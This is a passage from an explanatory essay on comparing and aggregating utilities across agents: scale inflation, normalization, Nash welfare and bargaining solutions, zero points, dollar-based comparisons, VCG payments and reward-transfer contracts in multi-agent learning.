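This defence depends on the scale, as a smaller example shows. One individual has a well-being of −220 and nine others have −200. Each of ten resources can relieve two points of suffering for the first individual or one point for any of the others. Giving the first individual all ten gains 20 points and brings everyone to −200, while giving one to each gains only 11. Chappell prefers the first distribution because it responds to greater need.

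If the first individual's points are only half the size of everyone else's, the individual starts at −110 on the common scale and gains one point from each resource. It is the best off of the ten and gains no more than anyone else, so neither utilitarianism nor a concern for the worst off supports giving it everything.

### The incentive to inflate a scale

If a planner allocates resources to maximise the sum of reported utilities, an agent's owner can gain by reporting larger numbers. Aziz (2019) points out in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that an agent that reports the highest utility for every item will get every item. If nine agents report a value of 1 per apple and the tenth reports 2, the tenth gets all the apples. Another owner can then report 3, and the reports can keep rising without limit. A planner who maximises the lowest utility creates the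 opposite incentive, because the allocation then favours the agent whose utilities are scaled down the most.

A developer can build an agent whose rewards are a thousand times larger than another agent's. The owner does not have to lie about the reward function, and an auditor who reads the code will find that the agent's report is accurate.

Better utility comparisons would remove the advantage of measuring payoffs in a smaller unit, but not the advantage of building agents that really gain more. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued that the strong claims of enhanced "posthumans" could give existing people a reason not to create them.

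A planner could cap the range of utilities that each agent may report. If exaggeration is not penalized, however, owners will multiply their agents' utilities until each agent's range reaches the cap. The result is the same as range normalization, and an agent with little at stake again counts as much as one with a lot. The cap also puts an owner who honestly reports a smaller range at a disadvantage. If the planner normalizes the reports instead, honest owners are not disadvantaged merely because others report larger numbers.

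Normalization still allows the subtler lies described earlier, but they carry a risk. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) examines a rule under which each agent's reported values must add up to the same total and each item goes to whoever reports the highest value for it. With three or more items, an agent that knows nothing about the others' reports cannot lie safely, because any lie might leave it worse off than honesty. An agent that knows one other agent's report can sometimes lie safely.

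Suppose two agents each divide 100 points among three items, and agent 1's true values are 50, 30 and 20. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 will report 44, 35 and 21, it can report 46, 36 and 18. It then has the higher reported value for the first two items and wins both, worth 80 in total, instead of only the first, worth 50. But if agent 2 had reported 48, 10 and 42, agent 1 would have lost the first item by telling the same lie, and ended up with 30 instead of 80.

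Even a planner whose objective does not depend on units may have to normalize agents' reports. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) uses the product of agents' gains, but shows in a two-agent example that an agent can exploit a mechanism that uses the raw size of reports. The paper therefore divides each report by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8).

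None of these methods stops an owner from entering more agents. Ten copies of an agent, each with a normalized range of 1, have ten times as much influence as one. Shulman and Bostrom consider a similar problem in voting, and suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A planner who adds utilities could give each owner a fixed total weight to divide among its agents, but would need to know which agents belong to the same owner.

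## Multiplying gains instead of adding them

A planner can avoid having to choose a common unit by multiplying the agents' gains instead of adding them. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the agents' gains above a stated zero point. If $R_i(\pi)$ is agent *i*'s expected return under the joint policy π and $d_i$ is its zero point, then

$$N(\pi)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R_i(\pi)-d_i\bigr)$$

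The zero point is often the disagreement point, the payoffs the agents receive if they reach no agreement. Some researchers take the *n*th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean and ranks joint policies the same way.

Suppose we multiply agent *j*'s rewards by a positive number *k*. Its zero point becomes $kd_j$, so the new score is

$$(kR_j-kd_j)\prod_{i\neq j}(R_i-d_i)=k\,N(\pi)$$

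When a joint policy's score is the product of the agents' gains, multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive constant multiplies every policy's score by that constant, so the ranking stays the same. Unlike range or variance normalization, the product does not require measuring how widely an agent's utilities spread over a list of options.

If all the gains are positive, maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains. A learner that improves this sum by adjusting its parameters θ follows the gradient

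$$\nabla_\theta\sum_i\log(R_i-d_i)=\sum_i\frac{1}{R_i-d_i}\,\nabla_\theta R_i$$

The gradient of the logarithm of the product of gains is a weighted sum of the agents' gradients, in which each weight is one divided by that agent's current gain. Multiplying an agent's rewards by ten makes its gradient ten times as large and its weight a tenth as large, so the two effects cancel. The weights also change during learning. When an agent's gain doubles, its weight halves.

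*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses weights of this kind, which fall as an agent's expected return rises. They come from a family of welfare functions, also used in *FairDICE* (2025), that add up $R_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ across agents. The family includes the sum of returns (α = 0) and the sum of their logarithms (α = 1), and it approaches the minimum as α grows. The weight on an agent's gradient is $1/R_i^{\alpha}$, so multiplying its rewards by *k* multiplies its influence by $k^{1-\alpha}$. With *k* = 10, that factor is 10 for the sum, about 3.2 for α = 1/2 and 0.1 for α = 2. The factor is 1 only at α = 1, where maximizing the sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of returns.

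In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), failing to match gives both players nothing, so we can set both zero points at 0. Each agreement then has a product of 4. If the players use a shared random draw to choose B with probability *p*, their expected payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*, and the product is

$$(2+2p)(2-p)=4+2p-2p^2$$

The product is highest at *p* = 1/2. As Stastny and colleagues point out, Nash welfare therefore favours a fair coin toss, which gives payoffs of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5. If we triple player 2's rewards, the coin toss scores 13.5 and each agreement scores 12, so the toss is still best.

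At the coin toss, the weights in the gradient are 1/3 and 1/1.5, so a unit for player 2 counts twice as much as a unit for player 1. B and S have equal sums at this exchange rate. The product therefore uses an exchange rate, but the rate comes from the players' gains instead of the units used to record them.

We can also understand the product in terms of percentage changes in the players' gains. Moving from the coin toss to B raises player 1's expected gain by a third and lowers player 2's by a third, so the average change is zero. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, call the solution with the largest product proportionally fair, because moving to any alternative never produces a positive average percentage change.

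Multiplying gains compares percentage changes, so an agent with little at stake has as much influence as one with a lot. Gains of (100, 0.01) and (50, 0.02) tie, although moving from the first plan to the second loses the first agent 50 units and gains the second agent a hundredth of a unit. If the units are comparable, this tie is hard to defend. But the product does distinguish between (100, 99) and (0, 100) apples, which range normalization scores equally. With gains measured from having no apples, the products are 9,900 and 0.

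A designer who wants to give some agents priority can raise each gain to a chosen power before multiplying. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses this version and credits it to the economist Ehud Kalai. With exponents of 3 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, the best lottery gives B a probability of 0.8. Equal exponents are still an ethical choice, but they have the same effect in any units, unlike equal weights in a sum.

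### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950) introduced the product of gains in *The Bargaining Problem* to answer how much two rational people with equal bargaining skill should each expect to gain from cooperating. He set each person's utility at 0 if they did not cooperate and left its scale arbitrary.

Nash imposed three conditions on the solution. No available bargain may be better for both people than the solution. If the available utilities are symmetric between them, both must gain the same amount. And removing options other than the solution must not change it.

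To see why these conditions lead to the product, we can choose units in which the bargain with the highest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available bargain can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1), with a small enough chance of the new bargain, would have a product above 1. We can therefore enclose all the available bargains in a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). By the third condition, (1, 1) remains the solution when we remove the points that are not available. Nash's bargain therefore also maximises the sum of the gains, measured in units that make the two gains equal.

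In Nash's main example, Bill and Jack can barter nine objects. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 14 × 4 = 56.

Nash notes that the units are arbitrary. If we multiply Jack's utilities by ten, the bargain with the highest product stays the same. But the highest sum now requires Bill to give Jack everything he owns and get back at most the pen, which leaves Bill worse off than not trading.

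Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, used the product of people's gains to rank outcomes for a whole society. They measured gains from an "origin", which they assumed to be one of the worst states for everyone, rather than from the result of a failed negotiation.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces some of Nash's conditions and derives a different two-person solution that also does not depend on the players' scales. This solution gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could get, and makes that fraction as high as possible. The rule is equivalent to rescaling each player's payoffs so that disagreement is 0 and the best feasible payoff is 1, then equalizing the rescaled payoffs instead of adding them.

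In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, the players' largest possible gains are 4 and 2. The coin toss gives each player three quarters of its maximum, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the same as Nash's. The two rules can differ in less regular games. Suppose two players get nothing without an agreement, and with one they can reach (20, 0), (0, 20), (15, 15) or any lottery over these outcomes. The table shows what happens when one more outcome becomes available.

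| Outcome added | Highest product | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| None | (15, 15) | (15, 15) |
| (20, 14) | (20, 14) | (15.4, 15.4) |
| (24, 0) | (15, 15) | (16, 13.3) |

Adding (20, 14) lets both players do better than before, yet maximising the product of gains leaves player 2 one unit worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shares the improvement with a lottery between (20, 14) and (0, 20). But adding (24, 0), which player 2 would never accept, raises player 1's largest possible gain and so shifts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in player 1's favour, while the outcome that maximises the product stays the same.

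The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule guarantees that better options never make anyone worse off only when the largest possible gains stay the same, as they do when we add (20, 14). An appendix by Stastny and colleagues lists the rule as "resource monotonic", which means that the guarantee always holds, but the last row of the table is a counterexample.

### Choosing the zero point

Multiplying gains requires a zero point for each agent, and raw rewards may not have a suitable one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0, multiplying the raw payoffs gives mutual defection a score of (−2) × (−2) = 4 and mutual cooperation a score of (−1) × (−1) = 1. Larger losses multiply to a larger positive number, so the worse outcome ranks higher.

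Mutual cooperation ranks first whether we measure gains from mutual defection or from −3, the worst payoff each player can get. With mutual defection as the zero point, mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 1. Exploitation gives one player a gain of 2 and the other a loss of 1, so the victim would refuse it. With −3 as the zero point, the product of the two players' gains is 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for exploitation.

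In bargaining problems, the choice of zero point can affect who gets what. Suppose player 1 in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game could get 1 without an agreement, while player 2 would still get nothing. The product is then (1 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*), and the best lottery chooses B with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) points out that players may therefore try to improve their disagreement payoffs to strengthen their position. A good fallback explains why someone can hold out for more in a negotiation, but it is a weaker reason to favour them in a measure of welfare.

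The fallback is clearest when agents can manage alone. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) use bargaining rules to choose between equilibria in which two travellers save time by cooperating at certain points on their routes. Each traveller's fastest solo journey would be a natural zero point for measuring gains. A game like Clean Up has no specified outcome if cooperation fails, so a designer has to choose a fallback, such as random play, selfish play or no apples at all.

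Papers differ on whether Nash welfare is invariant to added constants because they use different formulas. The formula in Stastny and colleagues' appendix subtracts each player's disagreement payoff, so a constant added to all of a player's payoffs cancels out, and the appendix lists the rule as invariant to positive affine transformations. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, take the geometric mean of raw returns and claim invariance only to changes of scale.

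Suppose we add 2 to all of player 1's payoffs in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, including its payoff for failing to match, but leave its zero point at 0. The product becomes (4 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 8 − 2*p*², which is highest when the players always choose S. Player 1 therefore loses the coin toss because of a bonus it gets whatever happens. Moving its zero point up to 2 would restore the toss.

Researchers often add a constant or set a floor to keep the logarithm defined. Fan and colleagues add a small positive number to each return in case it is zero, and consider only policies with no negative returns. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) requires every player's payoff to be at least slightly above zero.

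A larger constant makes the product behave like a sum. For a constant *C* much larger than the returns,

$$\log(C+R_i)\approx\log C+\frac{R_i}{C}$$

so adding up the logarithms ranks joint policies almost as adding up the returns would. If we add *C* to both players' payoffs in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, the best probability of choosing B is (*C* + 2)/4. It rises from 0.5 with no constant to 0.75 when *C* = 1, and reaches 1 when *C* = 2, so the product now makes the same choice as the sum. The units matter again too. With *C* = 1, tripling player 2's rewards before adding the constant lowers the best probability from 0.75 to about 0.42.

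### The expected product and the product of expectations

When outcomes are uncertain, a planner can average each agent's gain across outcomes and then multiply the averages, or multiply the agents' gains in each outcome and then average the products. A fair coin toss between (4, 1) and (2, 2) gives expected gains of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. But the product is 4 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected product is 4.

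Multiplying the expected gains violates independence, one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, because the toss scores higher than either B or S. Nash assumed independence for each person's own preferences, but his solution does not satisfy it for the pair.

The expected product satisfies independence but may conflict with what every agent wants. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5 (0.4 here). The geometric mean of the expected returns is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.4 for the second. The expected geometric mean is 0 for the first, because one user always gets nothing, and 0.4 for the second. Fan and colleagues prefer the second policy, although both users expect more from the first, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode.

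According to Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, calculating welfare for each episode and then averaging makes more sense when a single run matters most, while averaging returns first and then calculating welfare suits a policy that runs many times and accumulates rewards. For example, a delivery service that neglects a different street each day may be acceptable over a year. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), which studies agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards, multiplies expected utilities.

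If we average welfare over episodes, the choice between the product, its root and its logarithm also matters. Suppose we compare (2, 2) for certain with a coin toss between (3, 3) and (0, 0). The expected product is higher for the toss (4.5 to 4), but the expected geometric mean is higher for the certain outcome (2 to 1.5). The expected sum of logarithms is also higher for the certain outcome, because it is minus infinity for the toss. Rescaling one agent's payoffs changes none of these rankings, so we cannot use scale invariance to choose among the three measures.

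### Algorithms that use Nash welfare

The order of averaging and multiplying also affects how hard the learning problem is. If the environment is small and fully known, an algorithm can efficiently find a randomized policy that maximises the product of expected returns. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare, which multiplies before averaging, is much harder. Their proof uses an agent that visits items one at a time and decides which user gets each. Finding the allocation with the highest product is known to be hard, and even getting within some fixed factor of the best answer is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

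The agent also has to remember what each user has already received. Suppose one of ten users, chosen at random, gets a reward of 1, and the agent must then choose nine users to get 1 each. If it remembers the first user, it can leave that user out, so everyone ends up with 1. A policy that depends only on the current state leaves out the right user one time in ten, and otherwise leaves somebody with nothing.

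Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-Learning, stores an estimate of each user's future return for each action. It adds these estimates to what each user has received so far in the episode and chooses the action with the highest resulting welfare. Fan and colleagues claim that the estimates always converge, because each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together. But near a tie, an update can move them further apart. If two actions have estimated returns of (4, 1) and (2, 2), a tiny change in one estimate can switch which action the update uses, and so change the stored returns by much more.

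The experiments do not depend on that proof. In a simulated taxi service with several pairs of pick-up and drop-off points, Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare of the methods tested and the second-highest total. The method with the highest total used a weighted sum and mostly served the closest pairs.

A second environment tested scale invariance. Agents collected gold, gems and swords, each of which earned a separate kind of reward. With equal rewards, an agent that maximised a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, this agent collected swords and ignored gems. The agent that maximised Nash welfare collected about the same mixture under both reward settings.

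*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses Nash welfare to choose one policy for several parties whose rewards are estimated from their comparisons of responses. Suppose half the parties assign rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to responses A, B and C, while the other half assign 0, 0.5 and 1. All three responses have the same sum, but B has the highest product, so Nash welfare favours it. Because the estimates are uncertain, the algorithm scores each policy under the least favourable rewards that are still plausible given the data, and picks the policy with the best score. If the data cover the relevant responses well enough, the chosen policy's expected shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per party.

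This guarantee depends on a constant that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward to keep the parties' values positive. The constant cancels whenever a party compares two responses, so the right value cannot be learned from such comparisons. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that changing the constant may change the policy. Their guarantee therefore covers how well the algorithm maximises a given welfare function, and the designer still has to choose the zero point.

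They also assume that nobody gives feedback strategically, and cite later work showing that methods like theirs do not always reward honesty. As with range normalization, player 1 in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game can gain by reporting that S is worth 1 instead of 2. The lottery with the highest product then gives B a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.5.

Navon and colleagues apply the bargaining solution to training one model on several tasks. Summing the tasks' losses lets the task with the largest gradient dominate, much as an agent with large rewards dominates a sum of payoffs. Their method, Nash-MTL, treats the tasks as players that bargain over each small update to the model. A task's gain is the rate at which the update improves it, and if there is no agreement, the model stays unchanged.

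The resulting update is a weighted sum of the tasks' gradients, where each task's weight is one divided by its gain from the update. If two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths of 1 and 10, their weights are 1 and 0.1, so both tasks contribute equally. If the other tasks' gradients oppose a task's gradient, its weight rises to compensate.

Because Nash-MTL measures gains from the model's current state, nobody has to choose a zero point, and adding a constant to a task's loss has no effect. But it does not maximise the product of the tasks' final gains. Nash welfare would give less weight to a task that has already improved a great deal, and Nash-MTL does not.

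On QM9, a set of tasks that involve predicting properties of molecules, Nash-MTL performed 62% worse on average than models trained separately for each task, the best result among the methods for training a single model. Adding up the losses did 178% worse than separate models, and a simpler scale-invariant method did 78% worse, so most of the improvement over the plain sum didn't require bargaining. Nash-MTL also takes a lot of computation, because it requires computing every task's gradient and solving for the weights. Recalculating the weights less often made training up to about ten times faster on QM9, but noticeably reduced performance in some cases.

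### Comparisons of welfare rules

Kim and colleagues consider a family of welfare rules that runs from the minimum through the geometric mean to the average, and warn that a small move along it can produce a dramatically different policy. They compute a small set of policies instead of choosing one rule, so that for every rule in the family, at least one policy achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score. In a health programme that could contact only some of its beneficiaries at a time, three policies were enough to achieve 60% of the best score under every rule.

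The number of policies needed may grow with the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards across all stakeholders, so the units affect this method even though they do not affect the product. Multiplying one stakeholder's rewards by a hundred can increase the ratio a hundredfold and weaken the guarantee that a few policies will be enough.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) scores groups of agents by both collective return and Nash welfare. The agents cannot see each other's rewards, so each one learns to predict its own reward and uses that model to judge how well the others are doing. In the main experiments, all agents have the same reward function, so their rewards are already in the same units and the two scores differ only in how they treat the distribution of returns among agents.

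The most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, because somebody had to clean or do another job that lowered their own payoff. But the total and the worst-off agent's payoff sometimes rose together. In Clean Up, inequality-averse agents that relied on their own estimates of rewards produced more than similar agents that could see the true rewards, and their worst-off member got more than twice as much.

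In Commons Harvest, where the estimates were least accurate, the agents that could see the true rewards had the highest collective return. But almost all of the extra harvest went to one agent, so Mohamed and colleagues conclude that seeing the true rewards raised production but not welfare.

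## Money as a common unit

Multiplying gains avoids the need for a common unit, but money can serve as one if agents can pay one another. A planner can ask how many dollars each outcome is worth to each agent and add up the amounts. Under certain assumptions about the agents' preferences, the planner can use this sum to identify the efficient outcomes without judging whose dollar matters more.

An agent has quasi-linear preferences if its utility is the dollar value of the outcome plus the money it holds:

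$$u_i(x,m_i)=v_i(x)+m_i$$

An extra dollar is then worth the same to the agent regardless of the outcome or how much money it already has. If all the agents have such preferences and can pay each other freely, they have transferable utility. A $10 payment lowers the payer's utility by 10 and raises the recipient's by 10.

Suppose a seller values a bicycle at $60 and a buyer values it at $100. At a price of $80, each gains $20. At $65, the seller gains $5 and the buyer gains $35. The total gain is $40 at any price, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays.

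Side payments can also settle a disagreement about what to do. In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game with payoffs of (4, 1) for B and (2, 2) for S, now in dollars, player 2 prefers S. But if player 1 pays player 2 $1.50 for agreeing to B, each ends up with $2.50, more than the $2 each would get from S.

The same reasoning works for any number of agents. Suppose they are about to choose outcome *x*, but outcome *y* has a total dollar value that is higher by *D*. They can switch to *y* and change each agent's money by

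$$v_i(x)-v_i(y)+\frac{D}{n}$$

The first two terms cancel the agent's gain or loss from the switch, so every agent ends up better off by *D*/*n*. The payments add up to zero, so the agents need no outside money. An efficient outcome must therefore maximise the sum of dollar values, whatever payments go with it.

This argument relies only on how each agent trades outcomes against its own money, so changing the units of an agent's reward makes no difference. If we triple player 2's recorded rewards, a dollar is worth three points to player 2, and dividing the tripled rewards by three gives the same dollar values as before.

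The argument does not determine how the agents should divide the total. In the example, any payment between $1 and $2 makes both players better off than S would.

### Wealth, budgets and the choice of unit

Suppose an item is worth $100 to a rich principal and $60 to a poor one. An extra dollar adds 1 unit to the rich principal's well-being and 3 to the poor one's, on a scale we assume is comparable. The rich principal would pay $100 for an extra hour of free time, and the poor one would pay $15.

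| | Rich principal | Poor principal |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the item in dollars | 100 | 60 |
| Well-being per dollar | 1 | 3 |
| Value of the item in well-being | 100 | 180 |
| Dollars per hour of free time | 100 | 15 |
| Value of the item in hours | 1 | 4 |

The sum of dollar values is higher if the rich principal gets the item, but total well-being is higher if the poor one does. Adding up dollars weights each principal's well-being by one divided by the well-being they get from a dollar, so the poor principal's well-being counts for a third as much as the rich one's. The figures of 1 and 3 are an interpersonal comparison, so somebody who rejects all such comparisons cannot use them to criticize the dollar sum, but also cannot claim that the dollar sum measures total well-being.

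The dollar and well-being measures conflict when a planner gives the item to the rich principal without payment. If the poor principal instead owns the item and sells it to the rich one for $80, both gain $20, which is worth 20 units of well-being to the rich principal and 60 to the poor one.

The poor principal's valuation may also be low only because they have little money. If they inherited a fortune, they might offer $150 for the same item. That change would violate quasi-linearity, the assumption that an agent's dollar values do not depend on its wealth. The assumption is more reasonable for small purchases, because paying $10 for lunch hardly changes what the next dollar is worth to the buyer. Even if it holds for both principals, a dollar could still be worth three times as much to one as to the other.

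Limited budgets cause a different problem. Suppose an item is worth $100 to its owner and $150 to somebody who has only $40. Transferring the item would raise the total dollar value, but the second person can't pay enough for the owner to agree. Leaving the item with its owner is therefore efficient even though it does not maximise the sum.

Choosing money as the unit can also affect the comparison. If we measure in hours of free time instead of dollars, the poor principal values the item four times as highly as the rich one. Both measures describe each principal's own trade-offs correctly, but they give different comparisons because the two principals exchange hours for dollars at different rates. If both could buy and sell free time at one market price until their rates matched, the two measures would give the same comparison for small changes.

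### Could pay and does pay

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed versions of the New Welfare Economics' compensation test in 1939, and economists now call it the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. With quasi-linear preferences and no limits on payments, a change passes exactly when it raises the sum of dollar values.

But the test does not require anyone to pay. Taking the item from the poor principal and giving it to the rich one passes because the rich principal could pay $80 for it. If the rich principal pays nothing, the poor one loses something worth $60 to them. If the rich principal does pay, both are better off, so we can see that the change is an improvement without using the test.

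Defenders of the test sometimes reply that people who lose from one decision will win from another, so everyone gains in the long run. That is less likely if the same people keep losing, as poor people may when planners measure values by willingness to pay.

The economist Tibor Scitovsky found that without quasi-linear preferences, the test can approve both a change and its reversal. Suppose Ann has two loaves of bread and Ben has one cheese. A policy would leave Ann with one loaf and Ben with two cheeses. Each of them would rather have a loaf and a cheese than two of either. The policy passes because Ben could give Ann a cheese, making her better off than before, and still have one cheese himself. Once the policy is in force, repealing it passes too. Ann would get her second loaf back and could give it to Ben. He would then have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she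 would still have one loaf.

A researcher who ranks joint policies by total dollar gains is applying the Kaldor-Hicks test. If the agents cannot pay each other, a higher total means only that the winners could have compensated the losers had payments been possible.

### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

A planner who asks agents for their dollar values gives them a reason to exaggerate. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, removes that incentive by charging each agent for the cost it imposes on the others. Each agent reports its values, and the planner chooses the outcome *x*\* with the highest reported total. Agent *i* then pays

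$$p_i=\max_{y}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(y)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*)$$

The first term is the highest total the others could have had if the planner had ignored agent *i*, and the second is the total they actually get. After paying, agent *i* has its own value for *x*\* plus the others' reported values for *x*\*, minus the first term, which it cannot influence. Agent *i* therefore does best when the planner uses its true values to maximise the sum of everyone's values, so it has no reason to lie.

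Suppose that, among the ten delivery robots that share a road network, giving robot 1 priority would cost the other nine owners $45 in delays. Robot 1's owner must pay $45 to get priority. If priority is worth $60 to the owner because the robot is carrying blood, the owner pays and gains $15. If it is worth $1, an owner who exaggerates to get priority loses $44. Recording the robot's lateness in seconds instead of minutes no longer helps, because the payment is in dollars.

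However, the $45 goes to the planner, and the nine delayed owners get nothing. The mechanism also relies on quasi-linear preferences and cannot help an owner who values priority at $60 but has only $30.

In other cases, the planner must add money. For the sale of the bicycle, the mechanism charges the buyer $60, which is what the seller gives up, and pays the seller $100, which is what the buyer gains, so the planner must supply $40. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have private information about their own values, and either may turn out to value the item more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can then guarantee that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more, unless somebody subsidizes them or forces them to take part.

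### The cooperative-competitive value

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments don't aim to divide the gains from cooperation fairly. For two players with transferable utility, Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, propose a division that also depends on what each player could do to the other. They split a game with dollar payoffs *A* and *B* into two parts:

$$(A,B)=\left(\frac{A+B}{2},\frac{A+B}{2}\right)+\left(\frac{A-B}{2},\frac{B-A}{2}\right)$$

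In the first part, the players always get the same payoff. In the second, one player's gain is the other's loss. The cooperative-competitive (coco) value gives each player the highest payoff available in the first part plus the payoff it can guarantee itself in the second.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 earns $2.

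| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits | Half the total | Half of vendor 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 20, 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Airport | Beach | 40, 200 | 120 | −80 |
| Beach | Airport | 100, 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Beach | Beach | 50, 100 | 75 | −25 |

The highest total is $240, or $120 each. If the vendors cared only about outdoing each other, both would choose the beach, and vendor 1's competitive part would be −$25. Adding the two parts gives a coco value of $95 for vendor 1 and $145 for vendor 2. To achieve it, vendor 1 goes to the airport, vendor 2 goes to the beach, and vendor 2 pays vendor 1 $55.

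A player can get a higher coco value by being able to harm the other player. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, player 1 chooses between payoffs of (2, 2) and (2, 0). Player 1 can hurt player 2 without lowering its own payoff, so the coco value is (3, 1). If player 1 would lose more than player 2 by doing so, the threat is not credible and the value is (2, 2). The (3, 1) split may predict what negotiators would accept, but it is a weak reason to think that player 1 deserves more. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge a similar difficulty when someone demands payment from a neighbour for watering a lawn. The payment seems fair if they own the lawn jointly, but it may not if the neighbour merely enjoys looking at it.

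The players need payments to attain the coco value. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) points out that they can attain it if utilities are transferable. In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, the value is (2.50, 2.50), but player 2 cannot get more than 2 without a payment. Kalai and Kalai note that their assumption of quasi-linear preferences leaves out joint ventures and insurance in which one party dislikes risk more than the other. An agent with such preferences is indifferent between $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, so it would pay no more than its expected loss for insurance.

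*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the idea to Markov games with more than two players. It considers the score each group of players can guarantee itself, where the score is the group's total reward minus the total for everyone else. This score makes sense only if all rewards are in a common unit.

### Contracts between learning agents

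Artificial agents can make similar payments in reward instead of money. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. Unless an agent vetoes the contract, it changes their rewards by amounts that add up to zero.

Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0. Under the contract, anyone who defects pays 1.5 to the other player. A lone defector then gets −1.5 instead of 0, and the other player gets −1.5 instead of −3. Each player now does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both also have a reason to sign, because each gets −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

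Christoffersen and colleagues prove that self-interested agents maximise the unweighted sum of returns in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if all agents can see the full state of the game and the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onward. The proposer gets the whole benefit of the contract, because it can offer the others just enough to make them accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total is −2 and the other player would get −2 without a contract, so the proposer can get 0. They suggest limiting the size of transfers where fairness matters, even if this lowers the total.

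The theorem depends on the agents' units matching. Suppose player 1's rewards are multiplied by 3 while the payment for defecting stays at 1.5. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets −1.5 by defecting and paying, but −3 by cooperating, so player 1 still defects. Player 2 cooperates and also gets −1.5 once the payment is included. Both agents accept this contract because without it they would get −6 and −2. The contract was meant to produce mutual cooperation, but under it player 1 pays to defect while player 2 cooperates.

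In the original units, player 1 has given up 0.5 and player 2 has received 1.5, so the transfer has created one unit of reward. This could not happen with money, because a dollar moved from one account to another is still one dollar, whatever it is worth to each owner. In a reward transfer, the program subtracts a number from one agent's reward and adds the same number to another's, so whoever writes the program decides that a point for one agent is worth a point for the other. If an agent is a robot that represents its owner, adding points to the robot's reward does not compensate the owner.

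One of the test games, Emergency Merge, deliberately includes a large difference in reward scale. An ambulance is stuck behind slower cars and loses 100 points for every step until it has passed a merge, while each car loses 1. Suppose that giving way would save the ambulance 20 steps and delay each of three cars by 10 steps. The ambulance would gain 2,000 points and the cars would lose 30 in total, so the ambulance could pay them to give way. If the ambulance also lost only 1 point per step, it would gain 20, too little to compensate the cars for their loss of 30.

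In the experiments, agents with contracts achieved much higher totals in this game than agents that trained separately. Standard training worked less well in games where acting under a contract was harder to learn, so Christoffersen and colleagues first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. Agents trained this way usually matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total.

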